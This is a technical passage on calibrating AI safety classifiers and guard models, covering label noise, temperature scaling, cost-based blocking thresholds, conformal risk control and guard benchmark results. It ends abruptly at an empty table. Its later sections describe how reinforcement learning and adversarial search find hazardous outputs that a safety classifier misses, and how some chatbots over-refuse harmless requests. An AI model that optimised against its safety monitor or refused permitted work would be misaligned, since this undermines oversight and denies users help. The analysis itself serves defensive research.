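The example assumes the analyst knows which outputs are truly unsafe. In practice, the test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels, so the classifier can be calibrated to the raters' labels but not to the reference verdict.

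The rater with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2% calls 80% of hazards and 2% of safe outputs unsafe. A classifier that learned this rater's labels perfectly and could tell every hazard from every safe output would therefore score hazards 0.80 and safe outputs 0.02. Its ECE would be zero on a test set labelled by the same rater. Against the reference verdict, with hazards making up 5% of outputs, its ECE would be 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 2.9%.

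A better classifier that scored every hazard 1 and every safe output 0 would have the opposite results, with an ECE of zero against the reference verdict and 2.9% against the rater's labels. A team that chose between the two by their ECE on the rater's labels would pick the worse classifier.

The effect can be much larger on real data. Disagreement among the BeaverTails raters implies that at least 9.2% of their labels are wrong. If the test labels are no better, a classifier that was always correct and completely confident would have an ECE of at least 9.2%.

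Blind spots that raters share are harder to detect. A classifier learns a score of 0.10 for the dangerous dosage replies, and more labels from the same raters would confirm that score even though every one of those replies is unsafe.

The solution is to use expert labels and to sample low-scoring outputs separately. If experts checked 1,000 outputs from the low bin in the table, they would find about ten hazards, whereas the scores predict two. That difference is enough to show that the scores are too low, but not to measure the error precisely.

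### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

A team can often improve calibration without retraining the classifier, by fitting a simple formula to its scores on held-out labels. Two common formulas use the logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which the logistic function σ converts back into the score p:

temperature scaling: new score = σ(z/T)

Platt scaling: new score = σ(az + b)

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number, T. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875, a score of 0.02 becomes 0.125 and a score of 0.5 does not change. The team chooses the T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on the held-out labels. Scaling does not change the order of the outputs or any verdict based on a threshold of 0.5.

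John Platt proposed Platt scaling in 1999 for an older type of classifier. It adds a shift b that can raise or lower all the scores together. However, *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) uses "Platt scaling" to mean fitting a single temperature.

A single temperature can't correct every pattern of errors. Suppose all outputs in each bin of the table have that bin's average score. With T = 1.4, the low bin's predicted hazards rise from 18 to about 105, close to the actual 90, and the high bin's score falls to 0.73, almost exactly right. But the middle bin's score rises from 0.25 to 0.31, further from the correct 0.20.

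Wrong labels also distort the fit. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time when its confidence is 0.99, and someone flips 10% of the held-out labels at random. The classifier then appears to be right only 89% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 0.89 takes a T of about 2.2, which makes a well-calibrated classifier's confidence far too low. *Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018) reports that ordinary temperature scaling fails to find the best T even when only a few percent of the labels are wrong.

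*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a correction for teams that know or can estimate the labels' error rates. The method sorts the held-out items by confidence into equal-sized groups, estimates the classifier's accuracy on clean labels in each group, and chooses the T that brings confidence closest to those estimates. In the example with 10% flips, the estimate is (0.892 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.99, so the temperature stays at 1. Any error in the assumed rates carries over to the accuracy estimates and can affect the choice of T.

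Temperature scaling also needs scores between 0 and 1, because it leaves scores of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged at any temperature. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a classifier for replies that may involve images, with a scoring formula that allows intermediate probabilities. Na did not compare the formula with one that pushes scores closer to 0 or 1, so its effect on calibration is unknown.

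### Correcting for a different prevalence

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier goes wrong when hazards become rarer or more common than they were in its training data. The correction uses odds, the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe":

new odds = old odds × (odds of "unsafe" in use / odds of "unsafe" in training)

Suppose half of the training items were unsafe, so the training odds were 1 to 1, and an output scores 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of outputs are unsafe in ordinary use, the odds there are 1 to 99. The output's adjusted odds are then 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1/12, about 0.08.

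A score of 0.9 on balanced data means that outputs with that score are nine times as common among unsafe items as among safe ones. Suppose they make up 9% of unsafe items and 1% of safe ones. Among 10,000 ordinary outputs, 100 are unsafe and nine of those get this score, but so do 99 of the 9,900 safe outputs. Nine of the 108 outputs with this score are therefore unsafe, so the probability drops from 90% to 8.3%.

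The correction is valid only if the proportions of safe and unsafe outputs change between training and use and nothing else does, which statisticians call label shift. Within each class, the outputs in use must resemble those in training.

Safety data often violate the assumption. Research datasets contain many harmless replies to alarming questions, while ordinary traffic is full of recipes and spreadsheets. If suspicious-looking text were ten times rarer among safe outputs in ordinary use than in training, only about ten safe outputs would look like the output above, and its probability of being unsafe would be 48% instead of 8%. Real hazards may also be subtler than the ones researchers provoke, in which case fewer would score 0.9 and more would score low.

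Label errors need a separate correction, which must come before the correction for prevalence. Suppose the rater in the running example labelled balanced training data, and an output gets a score of 0.5. Correcting for the rater's error rates raises this to 0.615, or odds of 1.6 to 1, and correcting for a prevalence of 1% then lowers it to 1.6%. If the prevalence correction comes first, it gives 1%, and the error correction then turns that into a negative probability.

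The team also has to know the prevalence of unsafe replies in use. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the score of 0.9 becomes about 0.16 instead of 0.08. In reinforcement learning the prevalence changes as training makes them rarer, so the team has to update the correction regularly.

A calibration method that ignores prevalence can do harm while appearing to help. Liu and colleagues tested contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the classifier a blank text and adjusts all scores so that the blank scores 50%. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, gave a blank request a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 90 on every request. But a blank request is safe, so the classifier's answer was hardly a bias that needed correcting.

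Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on user requests for five of the six classifiers tested. But two of the seven test sets in that average contained only unsafe requests, where pushing scores towards "unsafe" tends to look like an improvement. For the WildGuard classifier, the method cut ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, one of these two sets, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, where 31% of requests were unsafe.

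### Calibration of guard models

Most evidence on real safety classifiers comes from guard models, or guardrails, which make the same safe-or-unsafe judgment as a cost classifier. Liu and colleagues ran what appears to be the first broad test of guard models' calibration, covering nine models and 12 datasets.

Every model was miscalibrated to some degree. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on requests, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, for MD-Judge. Several models, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%. On requests disguised to get past safety training, WildGuard's F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false alarms, was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. A guard can therefore make mostly good decisions even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

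The ECE also depended on which chatbot had written the replies. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's replies to 37.3% on Koala's. Liu and colleagues sorted only about 60 replies per chatbot into 15 bins. With so few replies per bin, even a perfectly calibrated guard can show a sizeable ECE by chance, so part of the range may be noise.

A classifier's score for a reply can depend too much on the user's request, an error similar to one that human raters make. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard on a blank reply. Llama Guard 3's score depended largely on the request. The average probability it assigned to the blank reply being safe was 62.9% when the request was safe, but 16.4% when the request was unsafe.

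Temperature scaling helped a little. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 requests that includes harmless ones with alarming wording, and applied it to the other datasets. Average ECE on replies fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine models, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. In another test, a temperature fitted on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better than the one fitted on XSTest.

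*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) later compared a new guard, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 existing guards from the ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, WildGuard, NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard families. Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in the text and measures whether it restores them better when given the label "safe" or the label "unsafe".

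The seven test sets were ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set and XSTest for requests; BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and XSTest-Response for replies; and PHTest, which here contained only harmless requests that look dangerous. The table shows LLaDA-Guard and five of the rivals. Ranking quality is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a guard scores unsafe items above safe ones. Ranking quality and F1 exclude PHTest. All figures are percentages.

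| Guard | Ranking quality | F1 | Average ECE | ECE on BeaverTails | ECE on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.66 | 84.91 | 8.75 | 14.18 | 15.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.34 | 78.05 | 9.51 | 26.64 | 7.53 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.73 | 84.83 | 10.91 | 12.70 | 23.82 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.59 | 82.33 | 11.81 | 12.69 | 29.47 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.58 | 83.23 | 12.63 | 18.54 | 30.46 |
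| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.06 | 82.75 | 13.84 | 11.99 | 23.54 |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 0.0875. Lek and colleagues also measured overconfident errors, the share of all test items that a guard got wrong with confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard made few of these errors, while Qwen3Guard, which ranked hazards best, made substantially more. The measure combines missed hazards and false alarms, so it can't show how often a guard labeled a dangerous text safe with high confidence.

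Average ECE alone would not reveal such errors. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their average logarithmic losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Logarithmic loss grows very large when a nearly certain verdict is wrong, so Llama Guard 4 probably made some of its mistakes with extreme confidence.

LLaDA-Guard's lead is narrower than it looks from the average. It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven sets, XSTest-Response, and five other guards did better on BeaverTails. Without PHTest, its average would be 7.7%, against 8.8% for WildGuard. Lek and colleagues credit the method of restoring hidden words for the better calibration, but when they had the same model predict the verdict directly, they reported only ranking quality and F1, not ECE. The improvement could also come from the underlying model or the training data.

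Those training data were half safe and half unsafe, and LLaDA-Guard's formula for converting scores into probabilities assumes the same balance in use. If 1% of real traffic is unsafe, a probability of 0.9 from this formula would also need to be lowered to about 0.08, assuming that only the proportions of safe and unsafe content differ between training and use (label shift).

The two studies' figures aren't comparable. WildGuard's ECE on BeaverTails is 23.2% in the first and 12.7% in the second, perhaps because the researchers sampled different items or set up the model differently. Llama Guard 3's is 32.3% in the first and 26.6% in the second. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) still found an ECE of 23% to 25% after extra training meant to make the guard's verdicts less sensitive to changes in wording.

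Label errors of around 10% can't account for all of that. BeaverTails also defines harm broadly, so a guard built for a narrower policy will classify some of the replies BeaverTails labels "unsafe" as safe with high confidence. ECE then partly measures the difference between the two policies.

Calibration tends to worsen further when the format changes. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of AI agents' actions and on policies supplied with each item. Every public guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one type of input it wasn't trained on.

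Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as requests, replies, conversations and records of one or several agents, and used them to retrain the smallest Qwen3Guard. The training compares the guard's confidence on each version of a case with the average probability the guard assigns to the correct label on the other versions. It penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on the unfamiliar formats fell by 35 points.

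The heavier penalty applies equally to overconfident "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, so it doesn't penalize missed hazards more than false alarms. The "correct" labels also come from public datasets, including BeaverTails. If a label is wrong, the training rewards confidence in the mistake.

### Safe RLHF's cost model over three rounds

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model each round as the policy it supervised changed, and tested the model on verdicts and comparisons from that round's data.

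| Round | Safety verdicts matched | Harmlessness comparisons matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.62% | 74.47% |
| 2 | 84.54% | 76.07% |
| 3 | 85.88% | 74.17% |

Accuracy on verdicts fell by 11 points after the first round, while accuracy on comparisons hardly changed. The later cost models ranked replies about as well as the first but were worse at separating safe replies from unsafe ones as the raters did.

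Several things changed at once, so the figures don't identify a cause. Besides the attack prompts added from the second round on, each round's replies came from a newer policy, and some had become harder to classify. One reply to a question about the ideal murder weapon began and ended with a refusal but discussed knives and guns in between. The mix of safe and unsafe replies also shifted, which affects accuracy.

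Dai and colleagues also changed the training procedure after the first round, adding a small penalty on large scores in the second and third. The penalty pulls scores towards zero, which makes the cost model less confident and so affects its calibration even where the verdict stays the same.

None of these figures measures calibration. The classification term in the cost model's loss is the logistic loss. If it were the only term, σ(C) would estimate the probability that a rater calls the reply unsafe, and a score of −3 would mean a probability of about 5%. But the comparison term and the penalty also affect the scores, so the estimate needs checking against labels.

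Testing each of the three cost models on the data from all three rounds would help separate the possible causes. If the first model also dropped to about 85% on later data, the more likely explanation would be the new prompts and replies or a change in the raters' standards. If it stayed near 95%, the later models' training would be the more likely explanation. Dai and colleagues released the data and training code for all three rounds, so other researchers could retrain the models, run this test and measure each model's ECE.

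## Setting the threshold when a missed hazard costs more than a false alarm

Even with calibrated scores, someone has to decide how risky an output may be before the system blocks it. If missed hazards and false alarms do equal damage, the system should block any output that is more likely to be unsafe than safe. If a missed hazard does far more damage, the system should also block many outputs that are probably safe.

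### The cost-based threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold from expected costs. Let p be the probability that an output is unsafe, and count damage in false alarms, so that a missed hazard costs R. Blocking the output does damage only if it is safe, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Letting it through does damage only if it is unsafe, so the expected cost is pR. Blocking is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ pR, which rearranges to

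p ≥ 1/(1 + R)

The threshold is 0.5 for R = 1, 0.1 for R = 9 and 0.01 for R = 99. With R = 99, a team should therefore block an output that is 98% likely to be harmless.

When R is high, the rule depends on the accuracy of the lowest scores, where calibration errors are easy to overlook. In the calibration example, 9,000 outputs had an average score of 0.002, but 1% of them were unsafe. With R = 200, the threshold is about 0.005, so the team should block these outputs, but it would let them through if it relied on their scores.

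### The threshold for noisy scores

A classifier trained on raters' labels learns η̃(x), the probability that a rater calls the output unsafe. The threshold has to be on the same scale. Substituting 1/(1 + R) for η(x) in the formula for class-conditional noise gives the corrected rule, which is to block an output when

η̃(x) ≥ ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)/(1 + R)

For the rater in the running example and R = 99, the threshold is 0.02 + 0.78/100, or 0.028. A team that used the uncorrected threshold of 0.01 would block all 10,000 outputs, because even a perfectly safe output scores 0.02.

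| Cost ratio R | Threshold on the true probability | Threshold on the noisy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.021 |

The two thresholds are equal when R equals ρ₁/ρ₀, which is 10 for this rater. A team that ignores label errors blocks too much when R is above that value and too little when R is below it.

At R = 99, the threshold is less than one percentage point above the score of a perfectly safe output, so the team needs to know the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate is 3%, every safe output scores at least 0.03 and the team blocks everything. If it is 1%, the team acts as though R were about 43. The standard error of half a percentage point from 1,000 expert labels is too large, and about 10,000 labels would reduce it to 0.14 percentage points. The miss rate matters much less, since raising ρ₁ from 0.20 to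 0.30 only lowers the threshold to 0.027.

Collecting more ratings per output also helps. The majority vote of three independent raters has a false-alarm rate of 0.12% and a miss rate of 10.4%. This puts the corrected threshold at 0.0101, almost the same as the uncorrected one. The benefit is smaller if raters make the same mistakes.

*Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting particle signals, points out that under class-conditional noise the only difficulty is choosing the threshold. A shared blind spot among raters also distorts the ranking, but a high cost ratio can partly protect against this. Raters flag the dangerous dosage replies 10% of the time, so a classifier that learns this rate as its score would still block them at a threshold of 0.028. If raters flagged them only 2% of the time, they would score the same as bread recipes, and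 no threshold could separate the two.

### Moving the threshold or weighting the loss

A team can instead build the cost ratio R into training by multiplying the loss on "unsafe" examples by R and leaving the threshold at 0.5. The classifier then learns odds that are R times the true odds. For example, an output with a 0.01 probability of being unsafe has odds of 1 to 99. With R = 99, the weighted odds are 1 to 1, and the output scores 0.5.

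If the classifier can learn the probabilities exactly, both methods block the same outputs. Elkan proves a matching result for changing the mix of training examples. Multiplying the number of safe examples by 1/R makes a threshold of 0.5 act like one of 1/(1 + R).

Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are and then moving the threshold. He bases this on his finding that changing the mix of examples has little effect on what Bayesian classifiers and decision trees learn. Moving the threshold also lets a team change R without retraining.

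*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* reaches a different conclusion for models too simple to represent the true probabilities. It shows that the best fit for these models depends on the cost ratio, and it recommends weighting the loss instead of moving the threshold. Such a model has to be inaccurate somewhere, and weighting makes it more accurate around the probabilities where the decision changes. If the model can represent the true probabilities, moving the threshold is optimal given enough data.

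Moving the threshold also leaves the scores as probabilities, which matters for a cost model in reinforcement learning. Weighting turns a 1% risk into a score of 0.5, so a limit on the average score no longer limits the share of unsafe outputs. A team that needs weighting would have to convert the scores back into probabilities before using them as costs.

Weighting also magnifies label errors. With a weight of 99, the rater's 190 false alarms count as much as 18,810 unweighted examples, or about twice as much as the 9,310 correct "safe" labels. A perfectly safe output then scores 0.67, so the classifier blocks everything. The correct weight for this rater is about 35, which corresponds to the threshold of 0.028.

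*Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (2019) proposes a way to rebalance noisy data without knowing the error rate. Rebalancing by the recorded labels alone has the same effect as using the uncorrected threshold, which is correct for symmetric noise only when R = 1. The method also tunes a second weight for class imbalance, so any correction for the noise would have to come from that weight.

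### Costs in a robot-control study

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions*, measured the effect of raising the cost of a miss. They simulated a two-link robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a region of stacked cargo. A small neural network learned the region's boundary from 5,792 labelled points, and the controller used it to keep the arm out. They kept the cost of classifying a safe point as unsafe at 1.

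| Cost of calling an unsafe point safe | Missed hazards | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 97.25% |
| 2 | 19 | 157 | 96.96% |
| 5 | 1 | 314 | 94.56% |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 | 93.32% |
| 10 | 0 | 482 | 91.68% |

Each further miss took more false alarms to remove. Raising the cost of a miss from 1 to 2 removed 58 misses and added 75 false alarms, or 1.3 per miss. Removing the last miss added another 73 false alarms. At a cost of 6.92, the network classed about 9% of the safe points as unsafe, compared with 2% at the start.

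The training formula adds 1 to each cost, so the network is trained with costs of 7.92 and 2. This is equivalent to a cost ratio R, in Elkan's sense, of about 4 rather than 6.92.

Hu and colleagues took these counts from the network's training points, and chose 6.92 because it removed every miss there. The result therefore doesn't show how many unsafe points the network would miss elsewhere. Their proof that the learned region covers the whole hazard also requires the unsafe training points to be close enough together. The arm did avoid collisions in the simulation, even when the hazard suddenly expanded three times.

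The labels came from the known shapes of the obstacles, so they contained no human errors. Requiring zero misses is risky with human labels, because a single safe item that a rater wrongly calls unsafe can determine the threshold. In the running example, the system would have to block all 190 false alarms, and because these look just like other safe outputs, it would block nearly everything.

### Capping the miss rate

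Instead of choosing R, a team can set the highest miss rate it will accept and minimise false alarms within that limit. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, describe a standard algorithm that works with any classifier that gives scores:

1. Set aside some of the known hazards and train the classifier on the remaining data.
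2. Score the hazards that were set aside and sort them.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which the probability of exceeding the cap stays below a chosen tolerance.

The third step leaves a margin for chance. With a cap of 5% and a tolerance of 5%, the team needs at least 59 hazards and may miss none. With 500 hazards, it may miss 16, or 3.2%. With a cap of 1%, it needs at least 299 hazards. If one output in a hundred is unsafe, experts would have to label about 30,000 outputs to find that many, unless the team searches for hazards deliberately.

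A cap still implies a cost ratio. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises the share of hazards caught from 95% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%. If 5% of outputs are unsafe, each extra hazard caught adds 38 false alarms. If 0.1% are unsafe, it adds about 2,000. Because the same cap can imply such different ratios, the team should calculate the ratio before adopting the cap.

Label errors usually make such a cap too strict. Raters label some safe outputs in the calibration set as hazards, and the threshold has to be very low to catch those too. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, 15% of the supposed hazards are safe. A threshold that meets a 5% cap on the noisy labels has a true miss rate of only 0.6%, but it flags 70% of safe items, compared with 36% at the right threshold.

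The effect is larger in the running example, where 32% of the "unsafe" labels are false alarms. Even a classifier that caught every real hazard would have to flag about 84% of the safe outputs to catch 95% of the outputs labelled unsafe.

Yao and colleagues correct the threshold for these errors, but the correction has to err towards assuming too little noise. An unbiased estimate of the noise will sometimes be too high, and the corrected threshold will then miss more hazards than the cap allows. They propose asking domain experts for lower bounds on the error rates.

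This theory assumes that raters are equally likely to miss every kind of hazard. In the dosage example, raters caught 390 of the 400 ordinary hazards but only ten of the 100 dosage replies. A classifier that caught every ordinary hazard and missed every dosage reply would have a true miss rate of 20%. Even after experts removed the false alarms, its measured miss rate would be 10/400, or 2.5%, so it could still meet a 5% cap.

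### Conformal risk control

A limit can also apply to the share of all outputs that are hazards and get through. Conformal risk control is a method for setting such a limit on average harm. It applies when a stricter threshold can never increase the harm on any output. For a yes-or-no loss, the team labels n outputs, counts the hazards that would get through at each threshold, and picks the least strict threshold for which

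(hazards let through + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit

With 1,000 outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine hazards. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that lets through more hazards than the limit allows.

A related method, Learn-Then-Test, makes this unlikely by requiring an upper estimate of the risk to stay below the limit. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a series of hypothesis tests, each of which treats a threshold as too risky until the data rule that out. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims about images, calculates the upper estimate with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded loss.

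Hoeffding's inequality requires a lot of data when hazards are rare. Using it to certify a 1% limit on missed hazards with 90% confidence would take more than 11,500 outputs with no hazard missed. A calculation designed for yes-or-no outcomes would take 230, also with none missed.

A classifier can stay within the limit on missed hazards and still raise many false alarms. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), researchers capped the share of tumour tissue that a program missed in medical images. Accounting for the cap during training, rather than only applying it afterwards, reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the cap.

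Standard conformal methods assume exchangeability, meaning here that the calibration outputs and later outputs come from the same source in no particular order. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested this assumption on AI agents that call software tools, with a 2% limit on the violation rate. When attackers stopped copying text word for word, a threshold set on the earlier attacks gave a violation rate of 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new data lowered the rate to at most 0.06%. Training a policy also changes its outputs, so a threshold set before training may not hold afterwards.

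### Guarantees based on wrong labels

These guarantees apply to the recorded labels. Suppose a filter lets through 100 hazards among 10,000 outputs, a rate of 1%. If raters miss 20% of hazards and raise no false alarms, they will label 80 outputs unsafe. The measured rate is then 0.8%, and the true rate is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times that.

A team that wants a true rate of 1% could compensate by aiming for a measured rate of 0.8%. If the raters' miss rate might be as high as 30%, the team should aim for 0.7%.

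The factor of 1.25 applies to hazards as a share of all outputs. The miss rate among hazards does not change if raters' errors don't depend on the item, because raters then mislabel the same proportion of missed and caught hazards as safe. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a cap on this rate means the same for noisy and true labels only if no safe items are labeled as hazards, or if the classifier is just guessing.

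False alarms by raters raise the measured share of hazards. If the filter also lets 9,000 safe outputs through, raters with a false-alarm rate of 2% will wrongly label 180 of them unsafe. The measured share is then 2.6%, and the team can't certify that the filter meets a 1% limit, even though it does.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of over-caution in a system that declines to answer questions it might get wrong. Randomly flipping 10% of the calibration labels reduced the share of questions it answered from 84.9% to 8.5% and the rate of risk violations from 0.11 to zero. The paper calls this highly desirable because label errors make the system more cautious rather than less safe.

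That conclusion depends on random label flips, which make many correct answers look like mistakes. If safety raters mainly overlook hazards, the measured risk will be too low, and a system calibrated on their labels will be less cautious than it should be.

### Where the cost ratio comes from

Choosing R means comparing four outcomes: blocking a hazard, letting one through, blocking a safe output and letting one through. Elkan's general formula uses the differences between them:

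R = (cost of passing a hazard − cost of blocking it) / (cost of blocking a safe output − cost of passing it)

He warns that people often measure these costs from different starting points. A team might count a useful answer as a gain of 1 and its refusal as a loss of 1, when the only loss is the missing answer. This doubles the cost of a false alarm. If R should be 99, the team will use 49.5 and set its threshold at about 0.02 instead of 0.01.

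A team can also calculate how high R would have to be to justify a particular safeguard. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for an accidental safeguard. It reports that some chatbots refuse more requests when the user attaches an image, even a blank white one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the blank image raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 12% to 63% and lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 18% to zero.

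The extra refusals are worthwhile only if a harmful answer is worse than a false refusal by at least

[(1 − prevalence)/prevalence] × (rise in false refusals/fall in harmful answers)

The table gives this break-even ratio for the three models with measurable effects on both sides.

| Model | 10% of requests harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 280 | 2,800 |
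| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34 | 380 | 3,800 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61 | 670 | 6,800 |

The choice of model changes the ratio by a factor of 2.4, while the assumed prevalence changes it by a factor of 100. Zhang and colleagues did not measure prevalence, and they advise against summarising their results in a single ratio. The blank image prevented only five harmful answers out of 100 for GPT-4o mini and six for Gemini, so small changes in those counts would change the ratio considerably.

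The formula also treats every harmless request as sensitive-sounding. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, the blank image did not change refusals of neutral requests. If only one harmless request in ten sounded sensitive, these two models' break-even ratios would be about a tenth as high. A team therefore needs to know what share of harmless requests sound sensitive, as well as what share of all requests are harmful.

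*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2026) expresses the same trade-off as a slope, (1 − prevalence)/(prevalence × R), on the curve that plots hazards caught against false alarms. With R = 99 and a prevalence of 5%, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if it catches at least another 0.19% of hazards for each percentage point it adds to the false-alarm rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it has to catch about another 10%.

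Existing thresholds also imply cost ratios that perhaps nobody chose. In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for unsafe requests that combine images and text, giving safe and unsafe examples equal total weight. They set the threshold at 0.4 to limit false refusals. If the scores are calibrated for an equal mix of safe and unsafe requests, this threshold implies R = 1.5. If only 1% of real requests are unsafe and nothing else changes, it implies R of about 150.

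With that threshold, the detector wrongly refused 5.5% of safe requests on one model and 12% on the other. It missed almost nothing in most categories, but it let through about 14% of requests that paired an unsafe image with innocent text. An overall cost ratio can therefore hide poor detection of one type of hazard.

Choosing R, how much worse a harmful answer is than a refusal, requires a judgment about the people affected, and they may disagree. None of these calculations can determine it. A team can at least try several values of R and check which outputs change from allowed to blocked. If values from 50 to 200 give nearly the same decisions, the team doesn't need to choose one.

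### Different costs for different hazards

With a single R, missing a crude insult counts as much as missing instructions for a nerve agent. If the classifier predicts a probability for each type of harm, the team can set a separate cost for each type. The team then multiplies each probability by its cost, adds the results, and blocks the output if the total exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm.

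For example, suppose missing a crude insult is as bad as five false alarms and missing a grave hazard is as bad as 10,000. A 3% chance of an insult adds the equivalent of 0.15 false alarms to the expected harm of not blocking, which isn't enough to justify blocking. A 0.05% chance of a grave hazard adds 5, which is more than enough.

In Elkan's credit card example, the loss from fraud depends on the size of the purchase. With his figures, a bank should refuse a $10 purchase if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if the probability is above about 4%.

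Thresholds for safety labels are hard to set because the most serious hazards are usually the rarest. The decision may depend on whether a probability is 0.01% or 0.05%, and few projects have enough labels to tell these apart. Capping the miss rate separately for each type of harm avoids having to put a number on how bad that harm is, but it still requires enough examples of that type. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) extends this approach to noisy labels with more than two classes.

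### Human review and abstention

Besides allowing or blocking an output, a system can send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, ask the user a question or decline to decide. Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, the reviewer is always right, and R = 99. The policy with the lowest expected cost is to allow outputs whose probability of being hazardous is below 0.1%, block those above 90% and review everything in between.

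If reviewers make mistakes at the running example's rates, the range worth reviewing shrinks sharply, to between about 0.15% and 4.2%. Above that range, blocking is better because a reviewer who misses one hazard in five would let too many through. More accurate reviewers reduce false alarms as well as misses, because the system can send them outputs it would otherwise block.

Reviewers' capacity may determine the threshold before error costs are considered. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which uses language models to detect phishing emails, describes a service where a 1% false-positive rate would send 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts. It therefore limits the rate of false alarms rather than misses. With a target of 1%, the false-positive rates from other methods' thresholds were off by 1.2 percentage points on average, while the conformal threshold kept the rate within the target.

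If reviewers can check only a fixed number of outputs, the team should send them the riskiest ones and decide what happens to the rest. If the team allows all the rest, it will miss any hazards among them, and a sudden rise in traffic would raise the miss rate even if the policy didn't change.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test of a very low threshold. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had a language model continue stories and trained a classifier to detect continuations in which someone was injured. The system discarded any continuation that scored above the threshold and tried another.

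"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" found that a classifier used to filter injuries out of story continuations could have very conservative thresholds without significantly reducing the quality of the stories. On ordinary prompts, filtering lowered the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which was close to the smallest measurable rate.

False alarms did little harm in this system because another continuation was usually about as good. That made R high and a low threshold acceptable. A chatbot that refuses a nurse's question about overdoses has no equally useful replacement to offer, so the same threshold could do much more harm there.

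The low failure rate also applied only to ordinary prompts. Contractors searching for failures with a software tool could find one in 13 minutes. Further training on such failures raised the time to 26 minutes but did not improve the failure rate on ordinary prompts. Redwood later added a note to its project announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for somewhat weak results.

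## What label errors do to a policy trained under the learned constraint

Redwood's contractors had to look for the classifier's mistakes on purpose. Reinforcement learning runs a similar search automatically, because it tries many behaviours and repeats those with high reward and low learned cost. These can include hazardous behaviours that the cost model misses. Training also suppresses harmless behaviour that the cost model wrongly flags.

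### How optimisation finds the misses

Suppose a system generates many candidate replies, discards those that a safety classifier flags, and gives the user the remaining reply with the highest reward. For one request, the 20 candidates with the highest rewards are all unsafe, and the classifier misses each one independently with probability 0.05. It catches all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, at least one unsafe candidate passes, and the user gets an unsafe reply because all 20 have higher rewards than any safe candidate.

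| Miss rate per candidate | 1 unsafe candidate | 20 unsafe candidates | 100 unsafe candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
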